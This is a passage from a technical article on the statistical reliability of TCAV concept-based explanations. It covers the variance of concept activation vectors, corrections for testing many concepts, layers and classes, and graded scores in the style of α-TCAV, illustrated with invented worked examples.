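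where $\Sigma_c$ and $\Sigma_z$ describe how much the activations vary from one concept picture or one random picture to the next. Adding up the variances of all the coordinates of the CAV gives a single measure of its variability. If that total is 1 for a single picture of either kind, the variability of the CAV is $1/M + 1/N$.

| Concept pictures | Random pictures | Variance between runs | Variance including the choice of concept pictures |
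|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0.0200 | 0.0400 |
| 50 | 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0233 |
| 50 | 3,000 | 0.0003 | 0.0203 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.0033 | 0.0133 |

Increasing the number of random pictures from 50 to 3,000 cuts the variance between runs to one sixtieth but only halves the total variance. An analyst with 50 concept pictures and 300 random ones gains more from adding 50 concept pictures than from adding 2,700 random ones.

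Wenkmann and Garreau also varied the size of the concept set. Larger sets generally made the CAV and the sensitivities more stable, but their effect on the TCAV score was less predictable. They warn that a larger concept set can still represent the concept badly.

Their main result is a proof that the variance of a logistic-regression CAV eventually falls as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. The proof assumes that the concept set stays fixed and, among other conditions, that random pictures lie on every side of the concept's average activation. The gradients don't change between runs, so the variance of each sensitivity falls at the same rate.

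To test this, they increased $N$ from 10 to 300, trained 50 CAVs at each value of $N$, and repeated the whole procedure ten times. They used four kinds of data: images, tables of personal data, film reviews, and images fed to models that also handle text. They report that the variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in all four.

The curves they fitted to the results are more mixed. Each has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ is the part of the variance that adding random pictures can't reduce. If $b$ were zero, a thirtyfold increase in $N$ would divide the variance by 30. The next table gives the factor by which each fitted variance falls between $N = 10$ and $N = 300$, for two layers of a ResNet-50.

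| How the CAV is computed | CAV variance, layer2 | CAV variance, layer3 | TCAV score variance, layer2 | TCAV score variance, layer3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 21 | 30 | 9.8 | 17 |
| Logistic regression | 6.9 | 7.5 | 3.6 | 10 |
| SVM | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

Only the difference of means comes close to the $1/N$ law over this range. The SVM directions hardly stabilize as $N$ grows, which matters because Wenkmann and Garreau say that the TCAV implementations for both TensorFlow and PyTorch train an SVM by default. The cause isn't clear. SVM training is random and may add noise that adding pictures would not remove, but with Wenkmann and Garreau's tabular data, starting the training from different random values made little difference.

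### Borderline inputs

In many of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score initially fell, then levelled off even while the CAV kept improving. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to borderline inputs, which are class inputs whose sensitivity is so close to zero that its sign changes between runs. They offer this explanation as an intuition and don't prove it, and it needs qualification.

Suppose the sensitivity of one zebra photograph settles towards a limit $\mu$ as the random set grows, and varies around it with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. If that variation is normal, the sensitivity is positive with probability

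$$P(S > 0) = \Phi\left(\frac{\sqrt{N}\,\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The table shows how often a run gives the less likely sign.

| $\mu/\sigma$ | $N = 10$ | $N = 300$ | $N = 30{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 49% | 43% | 4% |
| exactly 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the last photograph's sensitivity keeps changing sign between runs however many examples are used. The photograph with a ratio of 0.01 appears to do the same throughout the range that Wenkmann and Garreau tested, but its sign eventually settles. A permanent plateau therefore needs class inputs whose limiting sensitivity is exactly zero. Their gradients must be non-zero and exactly perpendicular to the limiting CAV, which would be a remarkable coincidence for a real photograph. A zero gradient isn't enough, because the sensitivity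 is then zero in every run and the input never counts as positive.

If a large class's limiting sensitivities are distributed smoothly around zero, the share of borderline inputs shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Even if all these inputs switched sign together, the score's variance would be proportional to the square of their share, so it would still fall as $1/N$.

Some of the observed plateaus probably have a simpler cause, a CAV that hasn't stabilized. In the ResNet-50 table, the SVM does worst on both kinds of variance. The film-review classifier shows the same pattern. In the later of its two layers, the fitted floor of the score variance was 0.037 with an SVM and 0.023 with logistic regression, but practically zero with the difference of means.

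*α-TCAV* also reports an experiment on bird photographs, with difference-of-means CAVs trained on 40, 160 or 400 examples. The variance of the ordinary TCAV score kept falling as the number of examples grew, but generally more slowly than $1/N$, which is the pattern near-zero sensitivities would produce.

An analyst with only 300 random pictures has the same problem whether or not the plateau is permanent. The analyst can easily see how serious the problem is by counting the class inputs whose sign changes between runs.

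### A thousand photographs share one CAV

For a fixed CAV, the TCAV score is an ordinary proportion. If the class inputs are a random sample from the class and the true proportion is $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{|X_k|}}$$

The standard error of a TCAV score near 0.5 is $\sqrt{0.25/50} \approx 0.07$ with 50 class inputs, so a score of 0.57 is only one standard error from neutral. The standard error falls to about 0.035 with 200 inputs and 0.02 with 625. More runs don't reduce this error if every run uses the same 50 inputs.

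The formula treats the photographs as independent votes, which is correct only while the CAV stays fixed. A different random set turns the CAV for every photograph at once, so many signs can change together. Let $p(v)$ be the fraction of the whole class with a positive sensitivity to the CAV $v$. Across runs that use fresh random pictures and fresh class inputs, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{TCAV}) = \frac{E[p(v)(1-p(v))]}{|X_k|} + \text{Var}(p(v))$$

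More class inputs reduce the first term but leave the second unchanged. Suppose $p(v)$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 across runs.

| Class inputs | Standard error if the votes were independent | Actual standard deviation of one run's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.122 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.106 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.101 |

With 1,000 photographs, the naive standard error is less than a sixth of the true one, because the photographs carry only as much information as about 24 independent observations. A binomial test that treated them as 1,000 independent observations would give apparently strong evidence from what is mostly the error of a single CAV. In a saturated layer, the 1,000 photographs carry only as much information as one observation.

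### One large random set or several small ones

Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts with a fixed number of random examples to divide them among many runs of modest size and average the scores. Once the variance of a single score has levelled off, making each random set larger barely reduces it further, whereas averaging $n$ independent runs divides it by $n$. When they divided 2,000 random examples into different numbers of runs, the variance of the average fell as the number of runs rose. They recommend one large random set for anyone who needs the direction itself, for example to steer a model.

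Their fitted curves show when splitting helps. If $R$ random pictures are shared equally among $n$ runs, each run has $N = R/n$ of them, and the variance of the average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{a}{R/n} + b\right) = \frac{a}{R} + \frac{b}{n}$$

Splitting the random examples into several runs and averaging the results reduces only the floor. With 300 random pictures, the fitted values for logistic regression in layer2 of the ResNet-50 give a standard deviation of 0.038 for one run and 0.016 for the average of ten runs of 30. In the later layer of the film-review classifier, the difference of means has almost no floor, so the standard deviation is 0.039 with or without splitting.

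*α-TCAV* argues that splitting also has a drawback. Each CAV comes from fewer examples, so it is noisier, and the expected score for an individual input moves towards 0.5. For a zebra photograph with $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$, a single CAV trained on 400 examples gives a positive sensitivity with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{400} \times 0.1) = \Phi(2) = 0.98$. If the examples are split into five batches of 80, the probability for each CAV is $\Phi(\sqrt{80} \times 0.1) = \Phi(0.89) = 0.81$, so the expected average of the five is also 0.81. The ratios in the table are invented, and the other figures are the expected score for one photograph and its standard deviation.

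| $\mu/\sigma$ | One CAV from 400 examples | Average over five CAVs from 80 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 ± 0.50 | 0.50 ± 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 ± 0.37 | 0.67 ± 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 ± 0.15 | 0.81 ± 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 ± 0.01 | 0.96 ± 0.08 |

Splitting reduces the spread of the result for borderline photographs, but it adds a bias when $\mu$ isn't exactly zero. For the clearer cases in the last two rows, it increases both the bias and the spread.

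*α-TCAV* acknowledges that a whole class behaves less simply, because biases in opposite directions can cancel. If half the photographs have a ratio of 0.1 and half have −0.1, the expected class score is 0.5 with or without splitting. If 70% have the positive ratio and 30% the negative one, a noise-free CAV would score 0.70, while the expected score is 0.69 unsplit and 0.63 in five batches. The error can also move the score past 0.5. If 60% of the photographs have a weak positive ratio of 0.02 and the rest have a strong negative ratio of −0.2, the noise-free score is 0.60, but the expected score is 0.39 unsplit and 0.36 in five batches.

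In the bird experiment, splitting reduced the variance of class scores. The researchers compared one CAV against five batches for ten attributes and ten classes, using three trained networks and 250 fresh draws per setting. The unsplit TCAV score was consistently the most variable. To resolve the dispute, they propose keeping one CAV and replacing the hard count with a smoothed score.

Part of the disagreement comes from which pictures each side splits between runs. Wenkmann and Garreau split only the random pictures and use the whole concept set in every run. *α-TCAV* models a split of all the examples, including the concept pictures, which makes each CAV much noisier. Suppose an analyst has 50 concept pictures and 400 random ones, and both kinds vary equally. Without splitting, the variance of a difference-of-means CAV is $1/50 + 1/400 = 0.0225$. Splitting only the random pictures across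 five runs leaves 80 per run and raises the variance by 44%, to $1/50 + 1/80 = 0.0325$. Splitting both sets would multiply the original variance by five. The photograph that scored 0.98 unsplit would have an expected score of about 0.95 if only the random pictures were split, and 0.81 if both sets were.

Splitting random pictures is therefore reasonable when the aim is a reproducible score, but splitting a small concept set usually isn't. Random pictures are easy to collect, so the analyst often doesn't have to choose between larger random sets and more runs. It makes sense to fix $N$ at a few hundred, do a pilot of ten runs, and use the spread of their scores to work out how many more are needed. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, 25 runs give a standard error of 0.02. That standard error covers only the noise from the random sets, and lowering it further makes a meaningless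 concept more likely to pass the t-test.

### A steadier direction and a smaller p-value

Changing how the CAV is computed can reduce the noise without extra pictures. Martin (2019), in the Cambridge master's dissertation *Interpretable Machine Learning*, compared ways of making TCAV more consistent and concluded that the difference of means was best, both for reducing the variance of the scores and for resisting small changes to the training pictures. Wenkmann and Garreau also found it the most stable method for a given amount of computing time on their tabular data.

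Aslam and colleagues compared the difference-of-means method SignalCAV with an SVM, using 30 CAVs per concept and a two-sided t-test. They averaged the results for 13 combinations of dataset and network, some of which are shown here.

| Data and network | Standard deviation, SignalCAV | Standard deviation, SVM | p-value, SignalCAV | p-value, SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, Inception-v3 | 0.123 | 0.251 | 0.025 | 0.115 |
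| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 0.040 | 0.120 | 0.000 | 0.055 |
| Wikipedia comments, RoBERTa | 0.000 | 0.162 | 0.000 | 0.032 |
| Synthetic shapes, ResNet-50 | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.051 | 0.031 |
| Synthetic shapes, Inception-v3 | 0.106 | 0.095 | 0.026 | 0.022 |

SignalCAV had the smaller standard deviation in 11 of the 13 combinations, and the smaller average p-value in ten, with one tie. The two exceptions, both with synthetic shapes, are in the last two rows. Aslam and colleagues explain the general pattern by the fact that an average uses every picture, whereas an SVM's boundary depends on the few pictures closest to it, which change from one random set to the next.

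That is good evidence that the difference of means gives steadier scores. Aslam and colleagues also describe the smaller p-values as a statistical advantage, but this doesn't follow, because halving the spread between runs doubles $t$ even if the average score stays the same. With 30 runs averaging 0.6, a standard deviation of 0.25 gives $t = 2.2$ and one of 0.12 gives $t = 4.6$.

A steadier method also makes meaningless concepts more likely to pass the t-test. Suppose random concepts have long-run averages with a standard deviation of 0.2, the invented value from the earlier illustration. With 30 runs and a spread of 0.25 between runs, about 65% of random concepts come out as significant. If the spread falls to 0.12, this false positive rate rises to about 82%.

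To find out which method has fewer false positives, a researcher would have to run random concepts through both and count how many come out significant. The comparison of p-values did not include this control. Stronger regularisation, which restricts how closely the classifier can fit its pictures, needs the same check because it also lowered the variance of the CAVs in Wenkmann and Garreau's tabular experiment, and so could shrink p-values.

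A stable concept direction can also be wrong. Aslam and colleagues suspect this happened on ImageNet, where TCAV scores from different layers generally agreed more closely with each other when the direction came from an SVM. They recommend using an SVM in such cases.

In the bird experiment, adding examples made the CAV a more precise estimate of a direction that mixed the attribute with species. Some attributes are much more common in certain species, so the difference between all birds with an attribute and all birds without it partly reflects species. To account for this, the researchers built a second reference direction by comparing birds within each species and averaging the results. As the number of examples grew, the class scores from some of the smoothed methods moved slightly further from the scores of this balanced direction.

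## Correcting for many concepts, layers and classes

An analyst who tests ten concepts in five layers for three classes runs 150 tests. Even if every p-value is valid and no concept has any effect, a threshold of 0.05 produces 150 × 0.05 = 7.5 false positives on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^{150}$, or 99.95%.

The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. How strict it has to be depends on the number of tests, which is easy to undercount.

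### Which tests to count

A family of tests consists of every test that the analyst could have reported if it had been significant, including tests left out of the paper. Suppose an analyst tests "striped" in five layers and reports only the layer with the smallest p-value. If the layers are independent, the chance of a false positive is 23% instead of 5%. Or suppose "striped" isn't significant, so the analyst blames the pictures and collects a new concept set, up to three times. Over four attempts, the chance of a false positive is 19%. An analyst who combines both practices runs up to 20 tests, which raises the chance of a false positive to 64%.

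Replacing poor pictures is often sensible. It adds no tests if the analyst rejects them before seeing any scores, but it does if a null result prompted the change. The same goes for choosing layers. In *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI*, de la Brosse, Garreau and colleagues (2026) applied TCAV to three networks that predict the presence or absence of two groups of aquatic insects. With 15 landscape concepts, such as hedgerows and wetlands, that makes 180 combinations of concept, network, insect group and outcome (15 × 3 × 2 × 2). They used one layer per network, and in one network they chose the layer that combines its three branches. Choosing a layer for its role in the network adds no tests, but trying five layers per network would have raised the total to 900.

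The claim an analyst wants to make is a good guide to which tests belong in a family, though no formula defines the boundary. If a significant result in any of five layers would have led the analyst to write "the network relies on stripes", the tests for all five layers belong to the same family.

### What TCAV studies have done

Kim and colleagues corrected for two hypotheses, although they tried colours, textures, objects, gender and race in two networks, and used every layer of one of them. They showed only results that had passed the test, so readers can't tell how many failed. Li sets the number of hypotheses equal to the number of concepts, which is right for one layer and one class. Li's example has three concepts, so the threshold should have been 0.0167, but Li omits the correction because there were few random sets. Having few random sets doesn't justify this, because it makes real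 effects harder to detect but doesn't reduce the number of tests.

Rahman and colleagues tested seven concepts in each of eight settings, or 56 tests per classifier, and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction separately to each group of seven. If no concept has an effect, this keeps the chance of at least one false positive in a group to about 5%, but the chance across eight independent groups is about 34%. They therefore required the target concept to pass the corrected test in at least six settings.

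Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, ran only four tests, covering two concepts and two classes in one layer. They report "polyp" as significant and "instrument" as not, but they name neither the test nor a correction in the main text. "Polyp" scored 1 in all 20 runs for abnormal images and 0 in all 20 for normal ones. These two results are probably one finding, because a step that raises one logit of a two-class network usually lowers the other.

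Related methods also lack a full correction for multiple testing. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) points out that Bykov and colleagues, who tested whether single units respond to a concept, used a threshold of 0.05 with no correction. Teneggi and Sulam corrected their betting tests, but only across a small set of concepts chosen in advance.

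### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose an analyst tests ten concepts at one layer for one class, then sorts the ten p-values from smallest to largest.

- Bonferroni compares every p-value with 0.05/10 = 0.005.
- Holm compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8 and so on, and stops at the first failure.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the p-value in place $i$ with $i \times 0.05/10$. It finds the last one that meets its threshold, then declares that one and all smaller ones significant.

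The p-values in the table are invented.

| Concept | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| black-and-white | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
| zigzagged | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| grassy | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
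| four-legged | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| dotted | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | none |
| dusty | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| metallic | 0.33 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| checked | 0.58 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| wooden | 0.81 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

Without correction, six concepts would be significant. "Grassy" is significant under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because "four-legged", which has a larger p-value, meets its threshold.

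Bonferroni and Holm both control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive in the family of tests. Both work regardless of how the tests are correlated. Holm never gives fewer significant results than Bonferroni and needs no extra assumptions, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni apart from its simplicity.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the significant results:

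$$\text{FDR} = E\left[\frac{\text{false positives}}{\text{all significant results}}\right]$$

The false discovery rate is the expected share of significant results that are false positives, with the share counted as zero when nothing is significant. Kim and colleagues said they used Bonferroni to control this rate. Bonferroni does control it, but only by controlling the stricter family-wise error rate, which is the probability of at least one false positive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent or have some kinds of positive correlation. A version that works for any correlation divides every threshold by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$, where $m$ is the number of tests. This sum is about 5.6 for 150 tests.

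A false discovery rate applies to the whole list, not to any one entry. Suppose the analyst adds ten concepts that obviously matter to the zebra class, each with a p-value of 0.001. "Dotted" then moves from rank 6 of 10 to rank 16 of 20, its threshold rises from 0.030 to 0.040, and it becomes significant even though its p-value hasn't changed. Under Bonferroni, the threshold would fall to 0.0025, and "black-and-white" would no longer be significant.

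*Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), a study outside the TCAV literature, recommends Benjamini–Hochberg for exploratory work with many tests. That suits an analyst who screens 100 concepts and will check the significant ones by editing images. The Holm correction is safer when one positive result could lead to an accusation, for example that a hiring model uses gender.

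Strict thresholds also miss real effects. With a normally distributed statistic, a test that detects an effect 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 detects it only about 22% of the time at 0.05/150. An auditor therefore shouldn't take a non-significant result as evidence that the model ignores the concept. Even in the small study by Storås and colleagues, pasting instruments into images that had none lowered accuracy on abnormal images from 94.3% to 78.3%, although the concept "instrument" wasn't significant.

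### How many permutations a correction needs

With $K$ shuffles or random concepts, a p-value can't be lower than $1/(K+1)$. For a Bonferroni-corrected result to be possible at all, this minimum must not exceed the corrected threshold:

$$\frac{1}{K+1} \le \frac{\alpha}{m}, \quad\text{so}\quad K \ge \frac{m}{\alpha} - 1$$

With 500 permutations, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, so a Bonferroni correction at 0.05 allows at most 25 tests. The study with 150 tests needs at least 2,999 permutations, and even then a test is not significant if a single shuffled score is as extreme as the real one. With 29,999 permutations, up to nine shuffled scores can be as extreme. Holm's method needs at least as many permutations as Bonferroni because its first threshold is the same. Benjamini–Hochberg can give significant results for 150 tests with 500 permutations, but only if at least six tests are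 significant together.

*Robust Semantic Interpretability* applied Bonferroni to its permutation tests and used 500 permutations. Its summary across layers covers seven concepts, which makes 35 tests over five layers. If those tests formed one family, the threshold would be 0.0014. No test could reach significance, because the smallest p-value possible with 500 permutations is 0.0020. The paper's formula hides this limit by permitting a p-value of zero. The paper does say that the number of permutations must grow in proportion to the number of layers. The worst-case running time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, since each extra layer adds tests and increases the number of permutations every test needs.

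Sharing random concepts greatly reduces the number of CAVs to train. If the ten concept sets are the same size, they can all be tested against the same 2,999 random concepts, and each CAV can be used for all three classes. With five layers and ten runs, this requires about 150,000 CAVs, compared with about 1.5 million if the labels are shuffled separately for each concept.

### When tests are correlated

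The 150 tests aren't independent. All five layers belong to the same network, and the three classes use the same CAVs. Results for concepts that share random sets are also correlated, because an unusual random set shifts every CAV trained against it. If two concepts are themselves random sets, each the same size as the shared random set, and the CAVs are differences of means, a photograph's sensitivities to the two concepts have a correlation of 0.5 in a single run. Averaging the sensitivities over ten shared random sets lowers the correlation to 1/11, or about 0.09.

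Averaging over random sets doesn't remove the correlation between layers. Aslam and colleagues measured the agreement between two layers as 1 minus the average absolute difference between their TCAV scores. In the last four layers before the penultimate one, agreement with the penultimate layer was mostly above 0.75. An agreement of 0.75 is not far above the 0.67 that two unrelated sets of scores spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have.

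Correlation between tests makes false positives cluster without changing their expected number. In the extreme case where all five layers always give the same result, the study has only 30 distinct tests. The expected number of false positives is still 7.5, but each one now appears in all five layers and looks like a finding replicated five times. Bonferroni still divides the significance threshold by 150, so the actual family-wise error rate is about 1% instead of 5%, and the analyst loses power unnecessarily.

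The maximum-statistic method of Westfall and Young takes advantage of the correlation. A family-wise error can occur only if the most extreme of the meaningless results passes the cut-off, so the method estimates how extreme that result usually is. For ten concepts, it could work like this:

1. Draw a batch of ten random concepts, the same sizes as the real ones. Run them through the same layers and classes, with the same random sets.
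2. For each of the 150 scores, take the distance from 0.5 and divide it by the standard deviation of random concepts' scores for that layer and class.
3. Record only the largest of the 150 values.
4. Repeat this for $K$ batches.
5. For each real test, count the batches whose largest value is at least as large as its own. If there are $b$ of them, the corrected p-value is $(1+b)/(K+1)$.

The analyst compares this p-value directly with 0.05. If results in neighbouring layers are correlated, the largest value in each batch tends to be smaller than it would be for independent layers, so a real concept needs a smaller value to be significant. The smallest possible p-value no longer depends on the number of tests. In principle, 19 batches are enough to reach 0.05, and 99 leave some margin. With 50 pictures per concept, five layers and ten runs, 99 batches need 49,500 CAVs and, if no picture appears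 twice, 49,500 pictures. That is about a third of what Bonferroni needs with shared random concepts.

Dividing by the standard deviation in step 2 matters if a layer is saturated. With ten random concepts and ten random sets of equal size, at least one concept will score 0 or 1 in all ten runs in about 76% of batches, even for a single class. Without the division, the largest distance in those batches would be 0.5, the maximum possible, so no concept in any layer could pass.

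*Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* also uses a maximum statistic, but simulates its distribution from the estimated correlations instead of shuffling. Its method, CUTTIE, is used to find the units of a network that carry information about the quantity being predicted. It groups the $M$ units of a layer into a tree by similarity. It then tests the whole layer, followed by its two branches, and continues down the tree only below clusters with significant results. The threshold for a cluster of $|C|$ units is $\alpha|C|/M$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, this is 0.05 for the whole layer and 0.05/$M$ for a single unit.

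The same scheme could work for TCAV with concepts in place of units. If five of ten concepts were textures, they could share one test at 0.025, and each texture alone would need a p-value of 0.005 or less. If the group passed but no single texture did, the analyst could still report that at least one texture matters. The error guarantee requires valid p-values and a tree that is fixed in advance or built from separate data. CUTTIE controls the error within one layer, so an analyst who runs it on five layers needs a further correction, such as starting each layer at 0.01.

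### Correcting an invalid p-value

A multiple-testing correction lowers the significance threshold but doesn't change the p-values. If a t-test gives a meaningless concept a p-value of $10^{-20}$, the concept will still count as significant after the threshold of 0.05 is divided by 150.

In the earlier t-test illustration, which used invented spreads, 96.5% of random concepts passed at 0.05 after 500 runs. About 94% still pass at the Bonferroni threshold for 150 tests (0.05/150), so a study with no real effects would report around 140 significant results after correction. With ten runs instead of 500, about 38% would pass, or 57 results. TCAV's false positive rate was 100% both before and after Bonferroni correction on the shark and apron controls in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, which fits this pattern.

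Rahman and colleagues saw a milder case in their image-editing audit. In classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, the rate of significant positive effects was 13% even after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction across seven concepts. With valid p-values and no real effects, the rate could not have exceeded 5%.

An analyst can check for this problem by repeatedly running the whole procedure, including the correction, on random concepts. If more than about 5% of these runs produce any significant result, the p-values are wrong.

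### Significant in one layer or in all of them

Studies often combine the results from several layers into one verdict per concept. If a concept counts as significant when it passes in at least one layer, the test needs a correction for the number of layers. Requiring significance in all layers needs no correction, because a concept that has no effect in some layer has at most a 5% chance of passing there. But this stricter rule misses many real effects. If the tests in five layers are independent and each detects a real effect 80% of the time, all five detect it only 33% of the time. The rule also rejects any concept that matters only in early layers, as a simple texture might.

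One formula covers both rules and everything between them. To claim an effect in at least $r$ of $n$ layers, sort the p-values and take the one in place $r$:

$$p = (n - r + 1)\,p_{(r)}$$

This works however the layers are correlated. Suppose "striped" has p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.015, 0.09 and 0.40 in five layers (invented again).

| Claim | Calculation | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|
| at least 1 layer | 5 × 0.004 | 0.020 |
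| at least 2 layers | 4 × 0.012 | 0.048 |
| at least 3 layers | 3 × 0.015 | 0.045 |
| at least 4 layers | 2 × 0.09 | 0.18 |
| all 5 layers | 1 × 0.40 | 0.40 |

The analyst can claim an effect in at least three layers if they chose the number three beforehand. Ten concepts and three classes give 30 combined p-values, which still need a correction such as Holm's.

The six-of-eight rule that Rahman and colleagues used is harder to assess, because it also required the target concept to have the highest average score. If all seven concepts were equally likely to come first, a given concept would do so in at least six of eight settings 0.02% of the time if the settings were independent, and 14% of the time (one in seven) if they always agreed. Requiring significance lowers both figures, and the true rate lies somewhere between them. Some of the settings were nearly duplicates. The eight combined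 two layers, two ways of choosing concept pictures and two sets of class inputs (melanomas and benign lesions). In the saturated last layers of two of the three architectures, the class inputs make no difference to the score, so if both sets used the same CAVs, four of the eight settings amounted to two. Rahman and colleagues wrote the rule into their code before the run that tested it, so they did not choose six because it gave the best result.

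A two-sided test could find "striped" significant in every layer even if the concept raised the zebra logit in some layers and lowered it in others. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* recommends testing several layers and checking that the sign stays the same, and the sign was consistent for six of the seven concepts. If the signs in five layers were independent coin tosses, they would all agree about 6% of the time, but neighbouring layers of one network are far from independent.

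*GCAV* (2025) tries to make scores more consistent across layers and measures success partly by the standard deviation divided by the mean. That ratio is an awkward measure for TCAV scores because their neutral point is 0.5, not 0. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a concept that averages 0.9 gets a ratio of 0.06 and one that averages 0.1 gets 0.5, although the two effects are equally strong and stable.

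None of these combined rules shows where in the network a concept matters. If "striped" has a p-value of 0.03 in one layer and 0.08 in the next, there is little evidence that the layers differ, even though only the first result is significant. The analyst has to test the difference between the two scores, for example by ranking it among the differences that random concepts show between the same two layers.

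## Replacing the yes-or-no count with a graded score

*α-TCAV* replaces the yes or no for each photograph with a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how large the sensitivity is compared with its noise. A photograph whose sensitivity has an uncertain sign counts as about 0.5, and a small rotation of the CAV changes the overall score only slightly.

### The graded vote

Suppose an analyst could collect unlimited concept pictures and random pictures. The CAV would stop varying, and photograph $i$ would have a fixed sensitivity $\mu_i$, its true sensitivity. With limited pictures, the measured sensitivity $S_i$ strays from $\mu_i$ with some standard deviation $\tau_i$. The method divides one by the other and passes the result through the normal distribution function $\Phi$:

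$$t_i = \frac{S_i}{\tau_i}, \qquad \text{graded score} = \frac{1}{|X_k|}\sum_{i \in X_k} \Phi(\kappa\, t_i)$$

The constant $\kappa$ sets how steeply the vote rises from 0 to 1. A very large $\kappa$ brings back the ordinary votes, and a $\kappa$ near 0 makes every vote 0.5.

If the gradient is zero, both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ are zero and $t_i$ is undefined, so the analyst has to choose a vote by convention. The natural choice is 0.5, since the concept has no effect on that photograph. The ordinary count gives such a photograph 0, the same as one with a strongly negative sensitivity.

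### Estimating the noise

For a photograph with gradient $g_i$, the variance of the sensitivity follows from the covariance matrix of the CAV:

$$\tau_i^2 = g_i^\top\, \text{Cov}(v)\; g_i$$

When the CAV is a difference of means, the analyst can get this number without building the matrix, which would have millions of entries in a layer with several thousand activations:

1. Take the dot product of $g_i$ with the activation of each of the $M$ concept pictures, and compute the variance of the results.
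2. Do the same for the $N$ random pictures.
3. Divide the first variance by $M$ and the second by $N$, and add them to get $\tau_i^2$.

Suppose there are 100 pictures of each kind, and the dot products have standard deviations of 3 and 4. Then $\tau^2 = 9/100 + 16/100 = 0.25$, so $\tau = 0.5$, and a sensitivity of 0.2 gives $t = 0.4$.

This is the calculation behind Welch's t-test. The sensitivity is the difference between the averages of two lists of numbers, and $\tau$ is its standard error. So each photograph gets its own test of whether the concept pictures differ from the random pictures along that photograph's gradient. With reasonably large sets, $\Phi(t)$ is 1 minus the one-sided p-value of that test.

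The five invented zebra photographs show the effect on a whole score. Suppose the two coordinates of the CAV vary independently, each with variance 0.2. Then $\tau$ is $\sqrt{0.2}$ times the length of the gradient.

| Photograph | Sensitivity | $\tau$ | $t$ | Ordinary vote | Vote with κ = 1 | Vote with κ = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| B | +0.2 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
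| C | +1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| E | +2.2 | 1.36 | 1.62 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| **Score** | | | | **0.80** | **0.72** | **0.64** |

With the second CAV from that illustration, photograph B changes sign and the ordinary score falls from 0.80 to 0.60. One graded score falls from 0.72 to 0.62, and the other from 0.64 to 0.58.

The first version of *α-TCAV*, from May 2026, used a logistic curve with the same steepness $\alpha$ for every input. The October 2026 revision gives each input its own noise estimate. This is an improvement because the noise in photograph A is twice that in photograph B, and no single steepness suits both. The revision also removes the problem of units, because multiplying the CAV by 10 multiplies both $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ by 10 and leaves $t_i$ unchanged. It therefore doesn't matter whether the software rescales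 the CAV to length 1.

### Two choices of κ

With $\kappa = 1$, each vote is a probability. The analyst treats $\mu$ as unknown and starts from a flat prior, which favours no value of $\mu$ over any other. If the measured sensitivity is normally distributed around $\mu$ with standard deviation $\tau$, then after the measurement $\mu$ is normally distributed around $S$ with the same standard deviation, and

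$$P(\mu > 0 \mid S) = \Phi\left(\frac{S}{\tau}\right) = \Phi(t)$$

For photograph B, $t = 0.4$ gives a probability of 0.66 that the true sensitivity is positive, whereas the ordinary score counts it as positive.

The abstract of *α-TCAV* describes this setting as a calibrated probability that the concept positively influences the model's output. This is correct for a single input. The class score of 0.72 is an average of these probabilities, so it estimates the share of zebra photographs with a positive true sensitivity, not the probability that stripes matter to the zebra class.

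Even for one input, the calibration is only as good as the flat prior, which treats an enormous sensitivity as no less plausible than a small one. If true sensitivities are in fact normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $\omega$, the correct probability is $\Phi(\kappa t)$ with

$$\kappa = \frac{\omega}{\sqrt{\omega^2 + \tau^2}}$$

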